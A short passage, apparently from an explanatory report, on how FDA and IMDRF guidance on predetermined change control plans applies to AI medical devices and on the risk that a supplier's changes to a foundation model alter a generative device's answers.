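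*FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. Other countries may also adopt predetermined change control plans, since the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has published its own guidance on them. *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Medmarc, 2026) describes this guidance as an attempt to harmonise the rules for software.

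Many generative devices rely on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that often comes from another company. If the supplier changes it, the device's answers could change even though the manufacturer has updated nothing and the patients are the same. The discussion paper raises this problem, which a plan for the manufacturer's own updates may not solve. According to the National Law Review, manufacturers may need to monitor the foundation model as well as their own.
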